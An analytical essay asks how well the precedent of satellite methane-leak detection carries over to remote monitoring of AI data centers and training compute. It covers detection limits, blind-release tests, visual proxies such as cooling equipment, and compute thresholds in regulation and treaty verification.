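# Where the satellite methane analogy fails for remote monitoring of AI compute

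## The comparison between methane plumes and AI training runs

Over the past decade, satellites that measure methane, a strong greenhouse gas, have let outsiders find large releases from oil wells, pipelines, coal mines and landfills without the operator's permission. Some writers on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) see this as a precedent for monitoring AI training. A few companies train the most advanced AI models in very large computing facilities, and a government that wanted to limit or inspect that work would have reason not to rely only on what the companies report. How useful the precedent is depends on what a satellite can detect in each case and what anyone can do with the result.

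### Methane leaks and the view from orbit

Methane is the main component of natural gas. Over twenty years it warms the climate about 80 times as much as carbon dioxide does, and the Environmental and Energy Study Institute (EESI) attributes about 30% of the warming since the Industrial Revolution to it. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025* that oil, gas and coal operations release 124 million tonnes of methane a year. Some of this escapes through leaky pipes and broken equipment, and some is gas that operators release on purpose, which the industry calls venting.

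A small number of sites emit much of the methane. EESI cites 2016 and 2017 work by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that found fewer than 0.2% of California's oil and gas, manure and waste facilities produced more than a third of the state's methane. The US Environmental Protection Agency counts any source of 100 kilograms an hour or more as a "super-emitter". Some of these releases end within hours, while others go on for months or years because nobody notices. Global Issues' *Most major methane leak alerts ignored despite climate threat* (2025) points out that the gas is odourless and invisible.

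Official emission figures have mostly come from the "bottom-up" method, which *Remote Sensing of Atmospheric Methane* (Veldman, Escudero and colleagues, 2025) describes as multiplying a level of activity, such as barrels of oil produced or number of cows, by an emission factor from earlier research. Many of these factors are old, and they ignore differences between sites and over time. Direct observation has usually shown the resulting estimates to be too low. In the Permian Basin, the largest oil-producing region in the United States, a satellite-based analysis found emissions more than double the bottom-up estimate. Aircraft and ground crews can also check the estimates, but their campaigns are expensive and short.

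Satellites detect methane by the sunlight it absorbs. The bonds between its carbon and hydrogen atoms vibrate when they absorb light at particular wavelengths, strongly so around 1.65 and 2.3 microns in the near infrared. Sunlight passes through the air, scatters off the ground and travels back up to the satellite's instrument. The more methane there is along this path, the less light arrives at those wavelengths. Every compound has its own absorption pattern, so the instrument can distinguish methane from water vapor or carbon dioxide. A map of the missing light shows the plume, which is the excess gas downwind of the source.

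Two types of satellite measure methane. Area mappers cover hundreds of kilometers at a time and give total emissions for a basin or a country. Point-source imagers observe small areas in detail. According to EESI, the Tanager satellites of the non-profit Carbon Mapper can locate a source to within a radius of 50 meters.

### AI chips, data centers and training runs

Modern AI models are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Running them takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, and AI chips are processors built to do it quickly. Analysts commonly use Nvidia's H100 chip as a unit, measuring the capacity of a facility with mixed chips in "H100-equivalents". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large sites through satellite images and permits, defines an AI data center as one or more neighboring buildings that run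 specialized AI hardware and share an owner or operator.

AI training sites use a lot of electricity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) considers a cluster of 20,000 H100s. Nvidia sells these chips in systems of eight that draw 10.2 kilowatts each, so the cluster's 2,500 systems would draw about 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling. A cluster of that size was large at the time. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site rose from about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to about 760,000 in May 2026, doubling every seven months.

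The same data center can do both AI training and inference. A training run is the long calculation that sets a model's parameters from data. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions, write code or do other tasks for users. One training run needs far more calculation than one answer, but the answers add up, and Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that inference already used most AI compute.

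"Compute" can mean the capacity of the chips or the amount of calculation done with them, and the difference matters for anyone watching from outside. Capacity is a rate, in arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s). The size of a training run is a total, in operations (FLOP):

$$C = R \times u \times t$$

Here $R$ is the peak rate of the chips, $u$ the fraction of that peak the run achieves, and $t$ its length in seconds. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used both measures. It required reports on clusters above $10^{20}$ FLOP/s and on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. At its peak rate, a cluster at the first threshold would need $10^{6}$ seconds, a little under twelve days, to reach the second. A real run would take longer, since no run achieves the peak. An observer who knew $R$ perfectly would still not know $t$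 or what the operations were for.

### Why compute is a candidate for monitoring

Sastry and colleagues give two reasons for governing AI through its hardware. The first is that compute is important to AI progress. Models have gained capabilities as developers used more compute to build them, and the compute behind notable systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. The second is that governing hardware is feasible. Chips are physical objects that can be found and counted, whoever holds them can keep others from using them, and a few firms dominate key steps in making them. None of this is true of data and algorithms, which anyone can easily copy once they are public. The paper itself compares chips to uranium, another physical input that passes through a few bottlenecks.

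Another argument for tying rules to compute is convenience. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so such rules affect almost no one else. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk", and places extra duties on their providers.

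Supporters of the approach know its weakness well. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) grants that training compute is relatively easy to measure but calls it "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", and argues that compute thresholds should not by themselves determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. On this view, the thresholds are a first filter that regulators can use to decide where to look more closely.

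"Easy to measure" here means easy for someone with access. Sastry and colleagues call AI supercomputers highly detectable because of their size and their demand for power and cooling, but add that finding a data center does not show which models are on its machines. Identifying the models would require the owner to monitor and report how customers use the machines.

### Two published comparisons

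The methane example comes from Jacob Steinhardt's essay *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*, which Clark (2026) summarized in *Import AI 446* in late February 2026. Steinhardt is cofounder and chief executive of Transluce, which LawZero's biographical page *Jacob Steinhardt* describes as a non-profit lab building public tools for understanding AI systems. The essay advises people with technical skills to build technology that changes what outsiders can know and what good behavior costs, rather than work only inside AI companies or move into politics.

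Steinhardt's essay opens with methane as an example. Oil and gas operations leaked huge amounts of it, Steinhardt writes, until infrared imaging made the leaks measurable from space, which led the European Union to require satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels. The essay then distinguishes three uses of measurement: to orient strategy, to shift incentives and to make rules enforceable. It places methane imaging under incentives, because an image ties a leak to a particular operator. Its AI example in that category is a public benchmark of model behavior, such as how often a model flatters or deceives its users.

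The essay discusses compute separately from methane satellites, when it covers enforceable rules, and says that the accounting methods needed to track large training runs are still at an early stage. Its climate precedents for enforceable rules are the chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers on which regulators test a car's fuel consumption, and the continuous measurement of industrial carbon dioxide. Both require access to the car or the plant. The essay uses methane satellites to support the general point that measurement can drive governance. Neither the essay nor Clark, who agrees with its general thesis, claims that a satellite could observe a training run.

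The essay also somewhat oversimplifies the methane history. The IEA describes the European import rule as a methane-intensity threshold that applies from 2030. It calculates intensity as emissions divided by the oil and gas brought to market, and satellites can help measure only the emissions. The IEA also sees no sign yet that methane emissions from fossil fuels are falling. Steinhardt writes that operators now repair major leaks within days of detection. Some do, but IISD's *UN report calls for scaling action on methane through data driven solutions* puts the response rate for MARS, the UN's satellite alert system, at only 12% in figures from October 2025.

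The other comparison is with carbon markets. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, by Joel Christoph (World Economic Forum, February 2026), proposes tradable permits for compute. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap the total compute available for them and require developers to hold permits. Independent evaluators would set a risk multiplier for each developer. For example, a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would need permits for half that amount if the multiplier were 0.5, and twice that amount if it were 2. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the scheme.

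Christoph calls compute "the input you can count" and compares counting it to measuring carbon emissions at the smokestack, noting that cloud providers already log and bill usage by the chip-hour. This is a good argument for the quality of the providers' records, but it doesn't show what an outsider could learn without them, and Christoph doesn't claim that it does. Christoph also acknowledges that "compute is not harm", that developers might split their work to stay under a threshold, and that governments could use the monitoring for surveillance.

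The hope of monitoring AI by satellite comes from a third group of writers, who study how countries could verify an agreement on AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) says that satellite surveillance is attractive because it needs no cooperation from the state under observation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends images as one method among several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) expects images to help find hidden data centers, especially when inspectors can then visit the suspect sites. These claims concern buildings, whereas in the ambitious version of the analogy outsiders police AI training as they police methane. That version combines Steinhardt's lesson with the satellites discussed in the verification literature, and none of these works argues for all of it.

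### The seven premises

Spelled out, that ambitious version needs seven things to be true.

1. *The signal is the thing that regulators want to govern.* The methane that dims the light is the same methane that warms the planet. With AI, the image shows a building and its equipment. An analyst infers chips from the equipment, calculation from the chips, capability from the calculation and risk from the capability, and each of these steps can go wrong.

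2. *Outsiders can find the sources.* For methane this holds for large releases, under clear skies and over suitable ground. The largest AI data centers are hard to miss. A small cluster in an ordinary building is a different problem.

3. *Outsiders can measure what they find.* A plume yields an estimate in kilograms per hour. The corresponding figure for a data center would be its capacity, and for a training run the total $C$, which also depends on time and use.

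4. *Outsiders can tell what activity produced the signal.* Methane policy can get by with little of this, since a tonne of gas does the same damage whether it leaked or someone vented it. A rule about training cannot. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) thinks satellites unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, let alone training from inference. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists it as an unsolved question whether anyone could reliably make the second distinction even from records of how busy the processors are, which is much more than a satellite has.

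5. *Outsiders can name who answers for the source.* A plume over a well leads to the well's operator, if the image is sharp enough and the ownership records are good. A data center may have one company as its owner and another as its user. Epoch AI lists the New Carlisle site, for example, with Amazon as owner and the AI developer Anthropic as user.

6. *A search that finds nothing means that little is there.* This is a claim about the whole territory, and it is much stronger than the ability to find some sources. It requires knowing how small a source the search would have caught, and how much of the ground it covered. Sastry and colleagues note that a builder might put a data center underground or inside another industrial facility, though they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden in this way.

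7. *A finding brings correction.* A methane leak often costs its operator money. The IEA estimates that fossil fuel companies could avoid more than 35 million tonnes a year at no net cost, because the captured gas would sell for more than the repairs. Even so, Horowitz, Escudero and Deguzman (2025) find that the path from methane data to action is less straightforward than one might expect. An AI developer has paid for the training run and wants it to finish. If the finding comes late, the developer already has the model, and there is no valve to close.

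The full argument needs all seven premises, so it fails if any one of them is clearly false. Narrower uses of satellites can still work because they depend on fewer premises. A regulator who wants to reduce methane in the air benefits from each repaired leak, however many others the satellites miss, and so doesn't need the sixth premise. A treaty that bans training above a certain size does need it, because a single undetected cluster might be the one that violates the ban. Someone who only wants to know whether a company has built the data center it announced needs to find the site and follow the construction, but hardly needs to know what the chips will do.

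The premises can also fail for both methane and AI. Satellites miss small methane sources, and most of the UN's alerts have gone unanswered. If outside monitoring of AI had the same two defects, the analogy would hold at those points, but the methane precedent would be discouraging.

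## The pollutant itself and the traces of a lawful activity

The first of the seven premises is that the signal is the thing regulators want to govern. Methane comes close to satisfying this premise and AI compute does not, for two reasons that are easily confused. The first is evidential, because a satellite observes methane itself, whereas an analyst has to infer AI compute from buildings and equipment. The second is normative, because a large methane leak is waste or a fault, whereas a large data center is ordinary lawful business. The evidential difference holds up well, but the normative one has many exceptions for methane, and a new law on AI could remove it.

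### How a spectrometer identifies methane

Many methane satellites carry an imaging spectrometer, a camera that records many narrow bands of light for each pixel instead of the usual three colors. NASA's EMIT instrument on the International Space Station records 285 bands for each 60-meter square of ground. The bands useful for detecting methane are the ones it absorbs, in the shortwave infrared.

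The raw measurement is the brightness of reflected sunlight in each band. To turn it into a map of methane, analysts commonly use a calculation called a matched filter. They first run a physical model of the atmosphere with and without extra methane, which gives the amount by which the gas would dim each band. They then look for this pattern, $t$, in the spectrum $x$ of every pixel:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,t}{t^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,t}$$

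Here $\mu$ is the average spectrum of the background, and $\Sigma$, its covariance matrix, describes how the background varies from pixel to pixel. $\hat{\alpha}$ estimates the excess methane along the light's path. It is high where a pixel is darker than its background at the wavelengths methane absorbs. Bands in which the ground varies a lot count for less. A plume appears on the map as a connected patch of high values.

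The filter also produces false matches. *Towards Operational Automated Greenhouse Gas Plume Detection and Delineation* (Bue, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes places where the map shows as much methane as a real plume although there is none. Some surface materials absorb light much as methane does, at least at the instrument's resolution, and very bright surfaces and gas flares also cause errors. Bue and colleagues estimate that such false readings make up 1–5% of the pixels in a typical map, while real plumes made up less than 1% in the aircraft surveys they examined. Gases that absorb at nearby wavelengths can also interfere. Carbon dioxide's absorption band at 1.61 microns overlaps with methane's at 1.65, and Veldman and colleagues note that the instruments with the sharpest images tend to separate wavelengths less finely.

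Analysts have two good ways to remove the errors. The first is to check the signal's shape. Batchu and Conserva (2026), in *Mapping global methane emissions from space with deep learning*, trained a model to use the surroundings of each pixel, since wind spreads a plume across the landscape while misleading ground stays in place. The second is to examine the spectrum more closely. Růžička, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection*, pick 40 points inside a suspected plume and pair each with similar ground outside it. They divide one spectrum by the other, which largely cancels out the ground and leaves the effect of the gas, then compare the result with methane's known absorption curve.

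The Harvard atmospheric chemist Daniel Jacob said at a 2023 workshop that "the atmosphere doesn't lie", according to the Salata Institute's *How Regulators Use Satellite Images of Methane*. That is fair as a comment on national emission figures. Analysts can still misread the light that satellites measure, but once they have confirmed the methane, they have found the harmful substance itself.

### What AI compute leaves to see

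A training run releases no substance of its own. The chips turn electricity into heat, and a joule of heat from training is the same as a joule from serving web pages. Outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence from construction, power supply, cooling and chip shipments.

Satellite images show construction as cleared land, then foundations, then roofs. The data halls, which house the servers, are usually the largest buildings on a site and have flat, pale roofs. Warehouses look similar, so the Federation of American Scientists suggests checking what surrounds a large building. If there are only trucks and loading areas, it is probably a warehouse. Analysts often need a hint about where to look. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers read in a news report that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, and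 recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. The images directly showed large buildings, but the researchers inferred the owner and purpose from the news report and the resemblance.

**Power supply.** A substation converts grid power to a voltage the site can use. In the United States, it usually appears as a gray lot with transformers and steel frames. In China, it is often inside a building, with only the cables visible. Backup generators are narrow rectangular units in rows beside the data hall. Gas turbines, which some sites run as their main power source, are larger and have round exhaust stacks. These are direct evidence of a large electricity supply, but they don't show how much power the site is drawing, and a substation next to a data hall may serve someone else.

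*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, argues that large data centers can be detected by their power supply lines. A data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, and public satellite images already show the transmission lines of aluminum smelters and desalination plants with similar needs. These examples are good evidence that such lines are visible, but also that they are not specific to data centers. A record of power use over time would be more specific. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, could recognize training in simulated records, but obtaining such a record from a real facility requires a meter on its supply.

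**Cooling and heat.** Cooling equipment is the best visual clue. Cooling towers stand in rectangular clusters and have large circular fan openings. Air-cooled chillers are container-like boxes with many smaller fans, usually in neat rows. This equipment is direct evidence of how much heat the site can remove. Epoch AI uses that to infer the IT power, then infers the likely type of chip from what the owner has been buying, and then the number of chips. This method has no starting point at some sites. The standard Amazon Web Services (AWS) data center, for example, has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Thermal satellites may be able to add evidence that a site is running, but neither heat nor fans are specific to AI.

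Epoch AI considers cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together enough to distinguish a modern AI data center from warehouses and factories. This test is useful but leaves out the most similar buildings, data centers that do other work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that images can distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and also warns that analysts may confuse data centers with other industrial buildings.

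**Chip shipments** are the only traces specific to AI hardware, and they come from sales records, which no satellite can supply. A sales record is direct evidence that a company bought the chips, but evidence of where they are and what they compute must come from other sources. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but knowing the owner may not reveal which facility houses the chips.

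### Direct observation and proxies

Both kinds of monitoring involve inference, since analysts work out the gas from the light a spectrometer measures. Methane absorbs the same wavelengths everywhere, and no operator can change that, but the relation between the fans on a roof and the chips below depends on engineering decisions, which differ between companies and countries and change over time. Epoch AI expects the AWS design without visible fans to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space. If so, cooling equipment will become a better proxy, but a new cooling method could just as well make it a worse one.

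The older bottom-up method in methane policy, which multiplies the number of wells by a typical emission, is a closer parallel to AI monitoring. Multiplying the number of chillers by a typical capacity is the same kind of calculation. Outsiders can now check methane estimates against the gas itself. For AI, satellites provide the chiller count that goes into the estimate. Analysts can compare the result with permits and company statements, but they cannot observe compute directly to test it.

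Růžička and colleagues worry that analysts are more likely to accept an ambiguous plume if there is suggestive equipment beneath it, which is a bias because they should judge by the gas itself. But an analyst looking for AI data centers has no equivalent of the gas and can judge only by the equipment.

Even a perfect measurement of compute would leave open what compute is a proxy for. Steinhardt, whose essay introduced the methane example, writes in *Building technology to drive AI governance* that carbon dioxide was a natural quantity to track because scientists understood how emissions cause warming, and that the right quantity for AI is less obvious.

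### Faults, permitted releases and lawful business

Deliberately vented methane absorbs light in the same way as leaked methane, so satellites can't tell them apart by their spectra. This weakens the normative contrast between methane and AI compute, which assumes that a methane plume means something has gone wrong.

The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator, has data on how often a plume is a fault. It commissioned or used survey flights in 2020, 2021 and 2023, sent operators of oil and gas sites and landfills 245 reports of plumes, and asked what had caused them. CARB's *Summary Report of the 2020, 2021, and 2023 Airborne Methane Plume Mapping* (2024) gives these results:

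| Outcome | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| The operator had not known of the release and could stop it | 40% |
| Normal operation within the rules, such as a working pressure relief valve | 12% |
| Maintenance, construction or another permitted short-term event | 27% |
| The operator found no source | 15% |
| No reply | 6% |

So only half of the causes that operators identified were faults they could fix. CARB relied on the operators' own explanations, though, and operators have some reason to prefer a lawful one. The aircraft could also detect sources of 5 to 10 kilograms an hour, far smaller than satellites can find, and the mix of causes may be different for the largest plumes. Still, a plume is at best a rough sign of a fault. The California Code of Regulations takes this into account by making the operator's duty depend on what an inspection finds. The operator must report venting, and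 must both report and repair a leaking component.

Coal mines are a harder case because they release methane deliberately and in very large amounts. They vent it mainly to keep the air underground safe. In May 2021, an aircraft survey measured up to about 5,500 ± 2,000 kilograms an hour from one Pennsylvania mine vent, more than fifty times the US threshold for a super-emitter. Carbon Mapper's *Coal Mine Venting in Western Pennsylvania* (2021) notes that US rules permitted this and did not require mines to burn the methane into less harmful carbon dioxide. "Just because a practice is legal doesn't mean it is right," said Carbon Mapper's chief executive, Riley Duren.

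The measurement was useful even without evidence of a malfunction, because the methane does its damage either way and the mine could capture or destroy some of it. *Temporal and spatial comparison of coal mine ventilation methane emissions and mitigation* covers a working mine in Virginia that installed equipment to destroy methane at one of its shafts in 2022. It compares satellite and ground measurements from before and after the equipment began operating. The first premise therefore holds for the permitted vent, because the signal is still the pollutant even though the release is lawful.

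Whether a training run above a legal compute threshold is a lawful activity depends on what the threshold does. Exceeding the one in the European Union's AI Act is lawful and only brings extra duties. Under a treaty that banned runs above some size, the same run would be a violation.

The ban would remove the normative difference but not the evidential one, because the halls, power lines and chillers would look the same the day before the prohibited run and the day after it started. Unlike a tonne of methane, the violation would not be harmful in itself. A run above the limit might produce a harmless model, and developers with more efficient methods might produce a dangerous one while staying below it.

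### Rules on harmless inputs

Defenders of compute rules can reply that the law often regulates things that do no harm in themselves. Christoph gives two precedents, carbon markets and bank capital requirements. Carbon markets are a poor example, because carbon dioxide does the damage that the permits are meant to limit. Capital requirements are a better example. Loans do no harm in themselves, but regulators require banks to hold more capital against riskier ones because a bank failure would be so costly.

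The reply answers the normative objection. Lawmakers don't have to wait until a model has hurt someone. They can make it an offense to run a large cluster without declaring it, even if the cluster only forecasts the weather.

A rule can also make violations easier to prove, if it covers the right thing. To enforce a limit on training runs, in FLOP, an observer has to find out what the chips computed and for how long. A rule on capacity, in FLOP/s, regulates the cluster itself, so an observer can show a violation without establishing how the cluster was used. The superintelligence treaty proposal takes this approach by requiring countries to report their compute. An undeclared site would then be a breach if it held enough AI chips, and a satellite image could give inspectors a reason to visit. They would still have to go inside, as the proposal notes, because the building might be full of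 ordinary web servers.

Christoph's precedents give less support to monitoring from a distance, because they involve regulators who have access to the activity they regulate. Bank supervisors can examine a bank's books, and carbon regulators can require a meter on the smokestack. A capacity rule also has a drawback that a methane rule mostly avoids. Most large clusters do lawful and harmless work, so most of the operators it burdens would never have caused the harm it is meant to prevent, whereas cutting methane from a mine vent always reduces warming, even when the vent is permitted.

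## Detection: how small a source can be found

Whether outsiders can find a source depends on its size, the observing conditions and whether they already know where to look. The largest plumes and data centers are fairly easy to find, so the comparison is more useful at smaller sizes. Methane researchers have measured how often they miss smaller sources, but AI researchers mostly haven't done the same for data centers.

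The probability of detection is the chance that an instrument finds a source of a given size when one is present. A detection limit is the source size at which that probability reaches a stated value, such as 50% or 90%, so a limit of 100 kilograms an hour means little without that value. A false positive is a reported source where none exists. Analysts can miss fewer real sources by accepting weaker evidence, but they will then report more false positives.

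Coverage is how much of the territory, and of the sources in it, a search takes in. Duren, Cusworth and colleagues (2025), in *The Carbon Mapper emissions monitoring system*, express this as a product, which they call completeness:

$$C = C_D \times C_S \times C_T$$

$C_D$ is the share of sources above the detection limit, $C_S$ accounts for the area imaged, and $C_T$ accounts for how often it is imaged. Suppose 80% of a region's sources exceed the limit, the images cover half the region, and half the sources are emitting when the satellite passes. The survey then finds 20% of the region's sources, even with an excellent instrument.

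Searching for unknown sources is also harder than confirming known ones. To confirm a leak, an analyst checks one spot for a plume. In a search, every patch of unusual ground in the image is another chance to mistake something else for a plume. Most published methane tests involve confirming known sources.

### Blind releases of methane

In a blind release test, experimenters release a metered amount of gas as a satellite passes, and analysts report what they find without knowing the rate or whether any gas was released. *Single-blind validation of space-based point-source detection and quantification of onshore methane emissions* (2023) reports the first such test of satellites. Five teams correctly identified 71% of the emissions, which ranged from 200 to 7,200 kilograms an hour.

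*Single-blind test of nine methane-sensing satellite systems from three continents* (Sherwin, El Abbadi and colleagues, 2024) used smaller releases. Over two months in late 2022, the researchers made 82 releases in the Arizona desert, some deliberately set to zero. They fed compressed natural gas from two trailers through a flow meter and out of a stack. Six teams produced 134 results, 13 of which were for satellites that had not taken an image. The other 121 were 46 correct detections, 41 misses and 34 correct reports of no methane, with no false positives.

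When gas was present, the teams detected it 53% of the time. They reported no false positives in 34 blanks, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. Teams with an underlying false positive rate of 5% would still have about a one in six chance of making no errors in 34 blanks.

Of the 41 misses, 25 came from Sentinel-2 and Landsat, land-imaging satellites not designed to detect methane. Detection limits also depend on who analyzes the data. Using Sentinel-2 data, the company Orbio Earth correctly identified every valid release, while a team from Nanjing University detected none.

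The conditions were close to ideal because the desert background was simple, the site held little besides the test equipment, and every team knew the site's exact coordinates. Sherwin and colleagues warn that these conditions may have made the teams look more sensitive than they would be in the field. In one image of a 401-kilogram release by the Canadian company GHGSat, patches along a nearby water body and a highway looked as strong as the real plume. GHGSat marked the water body as a likely error, but an analyst who did not know the release location would have had more patches to rule out.

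*Unlocking credible space-based methane sensing through a year-long single-blind test* (Reuland et al., 2026) describes a repeat of the exercise, run throughout 2025 with 12 satellite systems and 15 teams. About a third of the events were blanks, which gives a much better measure of false positives. The satellites designed for methane did very well. Carbon Mapper found all 31 releases that its Tanager-1 satellite could see and reported nothing in five blanks. GHGSat found 47 of 51 and reported one false positive in nine blanks.

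The results for Sentinel-2 show how differently teams trade misses against false positives:

| Team using Sentinel-2 | Releases found | Blanks reported as releases |
|---|---|---|
| Orbio Earth | 38 of 50 | 23 of 42 |
| Momentick | 37 of 69 | 12 of 63 |
| Kayrros | 12 of 69 | 0 of 62 |
| UN International Methane Emissions Observatory | 1 of 63 | 0 of 59 |
| Nanjing University | 0 of 67 | 0 of 63 |

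The totals differ because some teams skipped a phase of the test or discarded more images. Orbio Earth's 76% detection rate is less impressive because the team also reported methane in more than half of the blanks. The UN observatory, which runs the MARS alert system, has good reason to avoid sending a government a false alarm, but with Sentinel-2 this caution meant missing nearly every release. The releases were small for that satellite, whose detection limit Sherwin and colleagues put at roughly 1,000 to 5,000 kilograms an hour, so the table does not show how MARS performs on the very large plumes it mostly deals with.

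Machine-learning methods gave false positives in 19% of blank scenes, compared with 4% for other methods. Reuland and colleagues found that this difference was significant only for the land-imaging satellites, where the signal is weakest.

How sensitive a detector should be depends on its purpose. *Plume Segmentation from MethaneSAT with Cross-Sensor Transfer Learning and Physics-Informed Postprocessing* (2026) offers two settings of the same detection model. The sensitive setting kept 21 of 22 reference plumes with 8 false positives, few enough for a person to check. The paper recommends the stricter setting for regulatory reports, where each finding has to be defensible.

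### What a limit in kilograms per hour assumes

Duren and colleagues predict minimum detection limits of 64 to 126 kilograms an hour for Tanager-1. They calculate them from the instrument's noise:

$$\text{MDL} = 2\,\frac{M_{\mathrm{CH_4}}}{M_a}\,\frac{U\,W\,p\,\sigma}{g}$$

$U$ is the wind speed, $W$ the width of a pixel and $\sigma$ the noise in one pixel's methane reading. The other terms are the molecular weights of methane and air, the surface air pressure $p$ and gravitational acceleration $g$. The limit doubles if any one of the wind speed, pixel width or noise doubles. The predicted range assumes a wind speed of 3 meters a second, ground that reflects a quarter of the light and the sun halfway up the sky.

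This theoretical minimum assumes that a plume counts as found if it stands out in one or two pixels, but Carbon Mapper's analysts generally want to see more. Carbon Mapper's design goal was a 90% probability of detecting a source emitting 90 kilograms an hour, which it estimated would require a theoretical minimum of 63 kilograms an hour.

Field data suggest that Tanager-1 starts to miss sources well above these figures. Reuland and colleagues counted 762 plumes that it had found in the Permian Basin. As the plumes get smaller, the count levels off between 400 and 200 kilograms an hour and then drops sharply, even though small sources outnumber large ones there. The satellite therefore probably finds only some of the sources in that range. Its perfect score in the blind test is consistent with this, because Carbon Mapper knew the location and mostly used the satellite's most sensitive mode.

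GHGSat's own researchers have gone further and modeled how the conditions change the odds. Ramier and colleagues (2026), in *Performance validation of the GHGSat Methane Constellation via controlled releases*, fitted a curve to 125 releases that the company's satellites had either found or missed. In simplified form:

$$P(\text{detection}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln Z-\mu}{s}\right), \qquad Z \propto \frac{q}{n\,a\,(u+u_0)}$$

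$Z$ is the strength of the plume relative to the noise. It rises with the emission rate $q$ and falls with the noise $n$, the image blur $a$ and the wind speed $u$, because wind thins the plume. $\Phi$ is the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution, and $\mu$, $s$ and $u_0$ are constants fitted to the data. In the typical conditions of the tests, GHGSat had a 50% chance of detecting a source emitting 99 kilograms an hour. Across conditions around the world, the median emission rate for a 50% chance of detection is about 160 kilograms an hour.

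The 160 figure was added to the abstract late, after a reviewer pointed out that many people read only the abstract and would see only the more favorable number. The model also does not estimate the false positive rate, because the data contained only one false positive, and it applies to images aimed at known sites rather than to surveys of large areas.

Conditions in some regions are much worse than the median. Ember's *The geography factor* notes that strong winds and dark surfaces such as forest can hide even large emissions, and that mountains make some measurements harder or impossible to interpret. Clouds are a problem almost everywhere. Even at a desert site, GHGSat lost 42 of 107 opportunities to cloud in the 2025 blind test.

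### Searching without a known location

Searches need a different test, because nobody knows every source in a whole landscape. Batchu, Conserva and colleagues came close to such a test for NASA's EMIT in *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (2026). They trained a model on 3.6 million simulated plumes laid over real images. The model found 33% of the weakest simulated plumes held back for testing, equivalent to 125 to 250 kilograms an hour in a typical wind, and 93% of the strongest. It also found five of the seven blind releases.

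The model then produced 1,513 detections in 20,000 real images where NASA's analysts expected few plumes. A closer look at the spectra supported 355 of these as probable methane and left 1,158 unconfirmed, about one for every 17 images. That rate is low, since each image covers an area about 120 kilometers on each side, but about three-quarters of the detections were unconfirmed. When the same method is used to look for something rarer, a larger share of its detections will be false.

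Checking findings by hand slows a search. Růžička and colleagues describe how an analyst reviews all of EMIT's methane maps manually each day, which keeps false positives low but takes a lot of time.

Area is the other constraint. Tanager-1 can image 250,000 square kilometers a day, so a single pass over all the land on Earth would take it about 600 days. Its most sensitive mode is slower because the satellite tilts backward as it flies to expose each spot four times, which shortens the longest possible image from 443 kilometers to 62. A single satellite can't look for weak sources and cover a lot of ground at once, so Carbon Mapper concentrates on regions with known oil fields, mines and landfills.

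### How outsiders find data centers

Epoch AI usually learns about a data center from text. Its researchers read company announcements, news, social media posts and commercial databases, and they draw on the group's earlier list of AI clusters. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, was already on that list, and the data company Aterio had reported another Texas site, Goodnight. The researchers mostly use satellite images afterward, to locate the site and track construction. If the images don't show the site, they use AI tools to look for a document with a more precise address, such as a building permit.

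Most of this work is equivalent to confirming a methane source rather than discovering one, though the images do sometimes lead to discoveries. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, the researchers came across sites belonging to Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, but they were already searching in a place where data centers cluster.

Satellites can photograph a site without anyone's consent, but knowing where to point them has so far depended on a free press, companies that talk about their projects, and local governments that post permits online. Most of the sites in Epoch AI's database are in the United States. Epoch AI says that the publication of permits varies within the country and even more around the world.

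On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. It estimates the world total separately, from chip sales, so it can estimate how much capacity the database is missing without locating that capacity. Methane researchers make a similar comparison between a basin's total emissions, measured by area mappers, and the sum of the plumes they have located.

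The 46% is not a probability of detection, because Epoch AI prioritizes sites with the most computing capacity and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024. Some of the missing capacity is therefore detectable. The figure also doesn't show whether the missing capacity is in a few large sites that haven't been catalogued yet or in many small ones. Epoch AI warns that data centers under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount.

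A search by images alone would be expensive. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices for commercial images from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, one full set for a country the size of the United States would cost about $140 million. Free Sentinel-2 images can show cleared land and new roofs, so a searcher could use them first and buy sharp images only of promising places. The sharp images would still be needed because the fans on a cooling unit are visible only at a resolution of about 30 centimeters.

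### Where the signature fades

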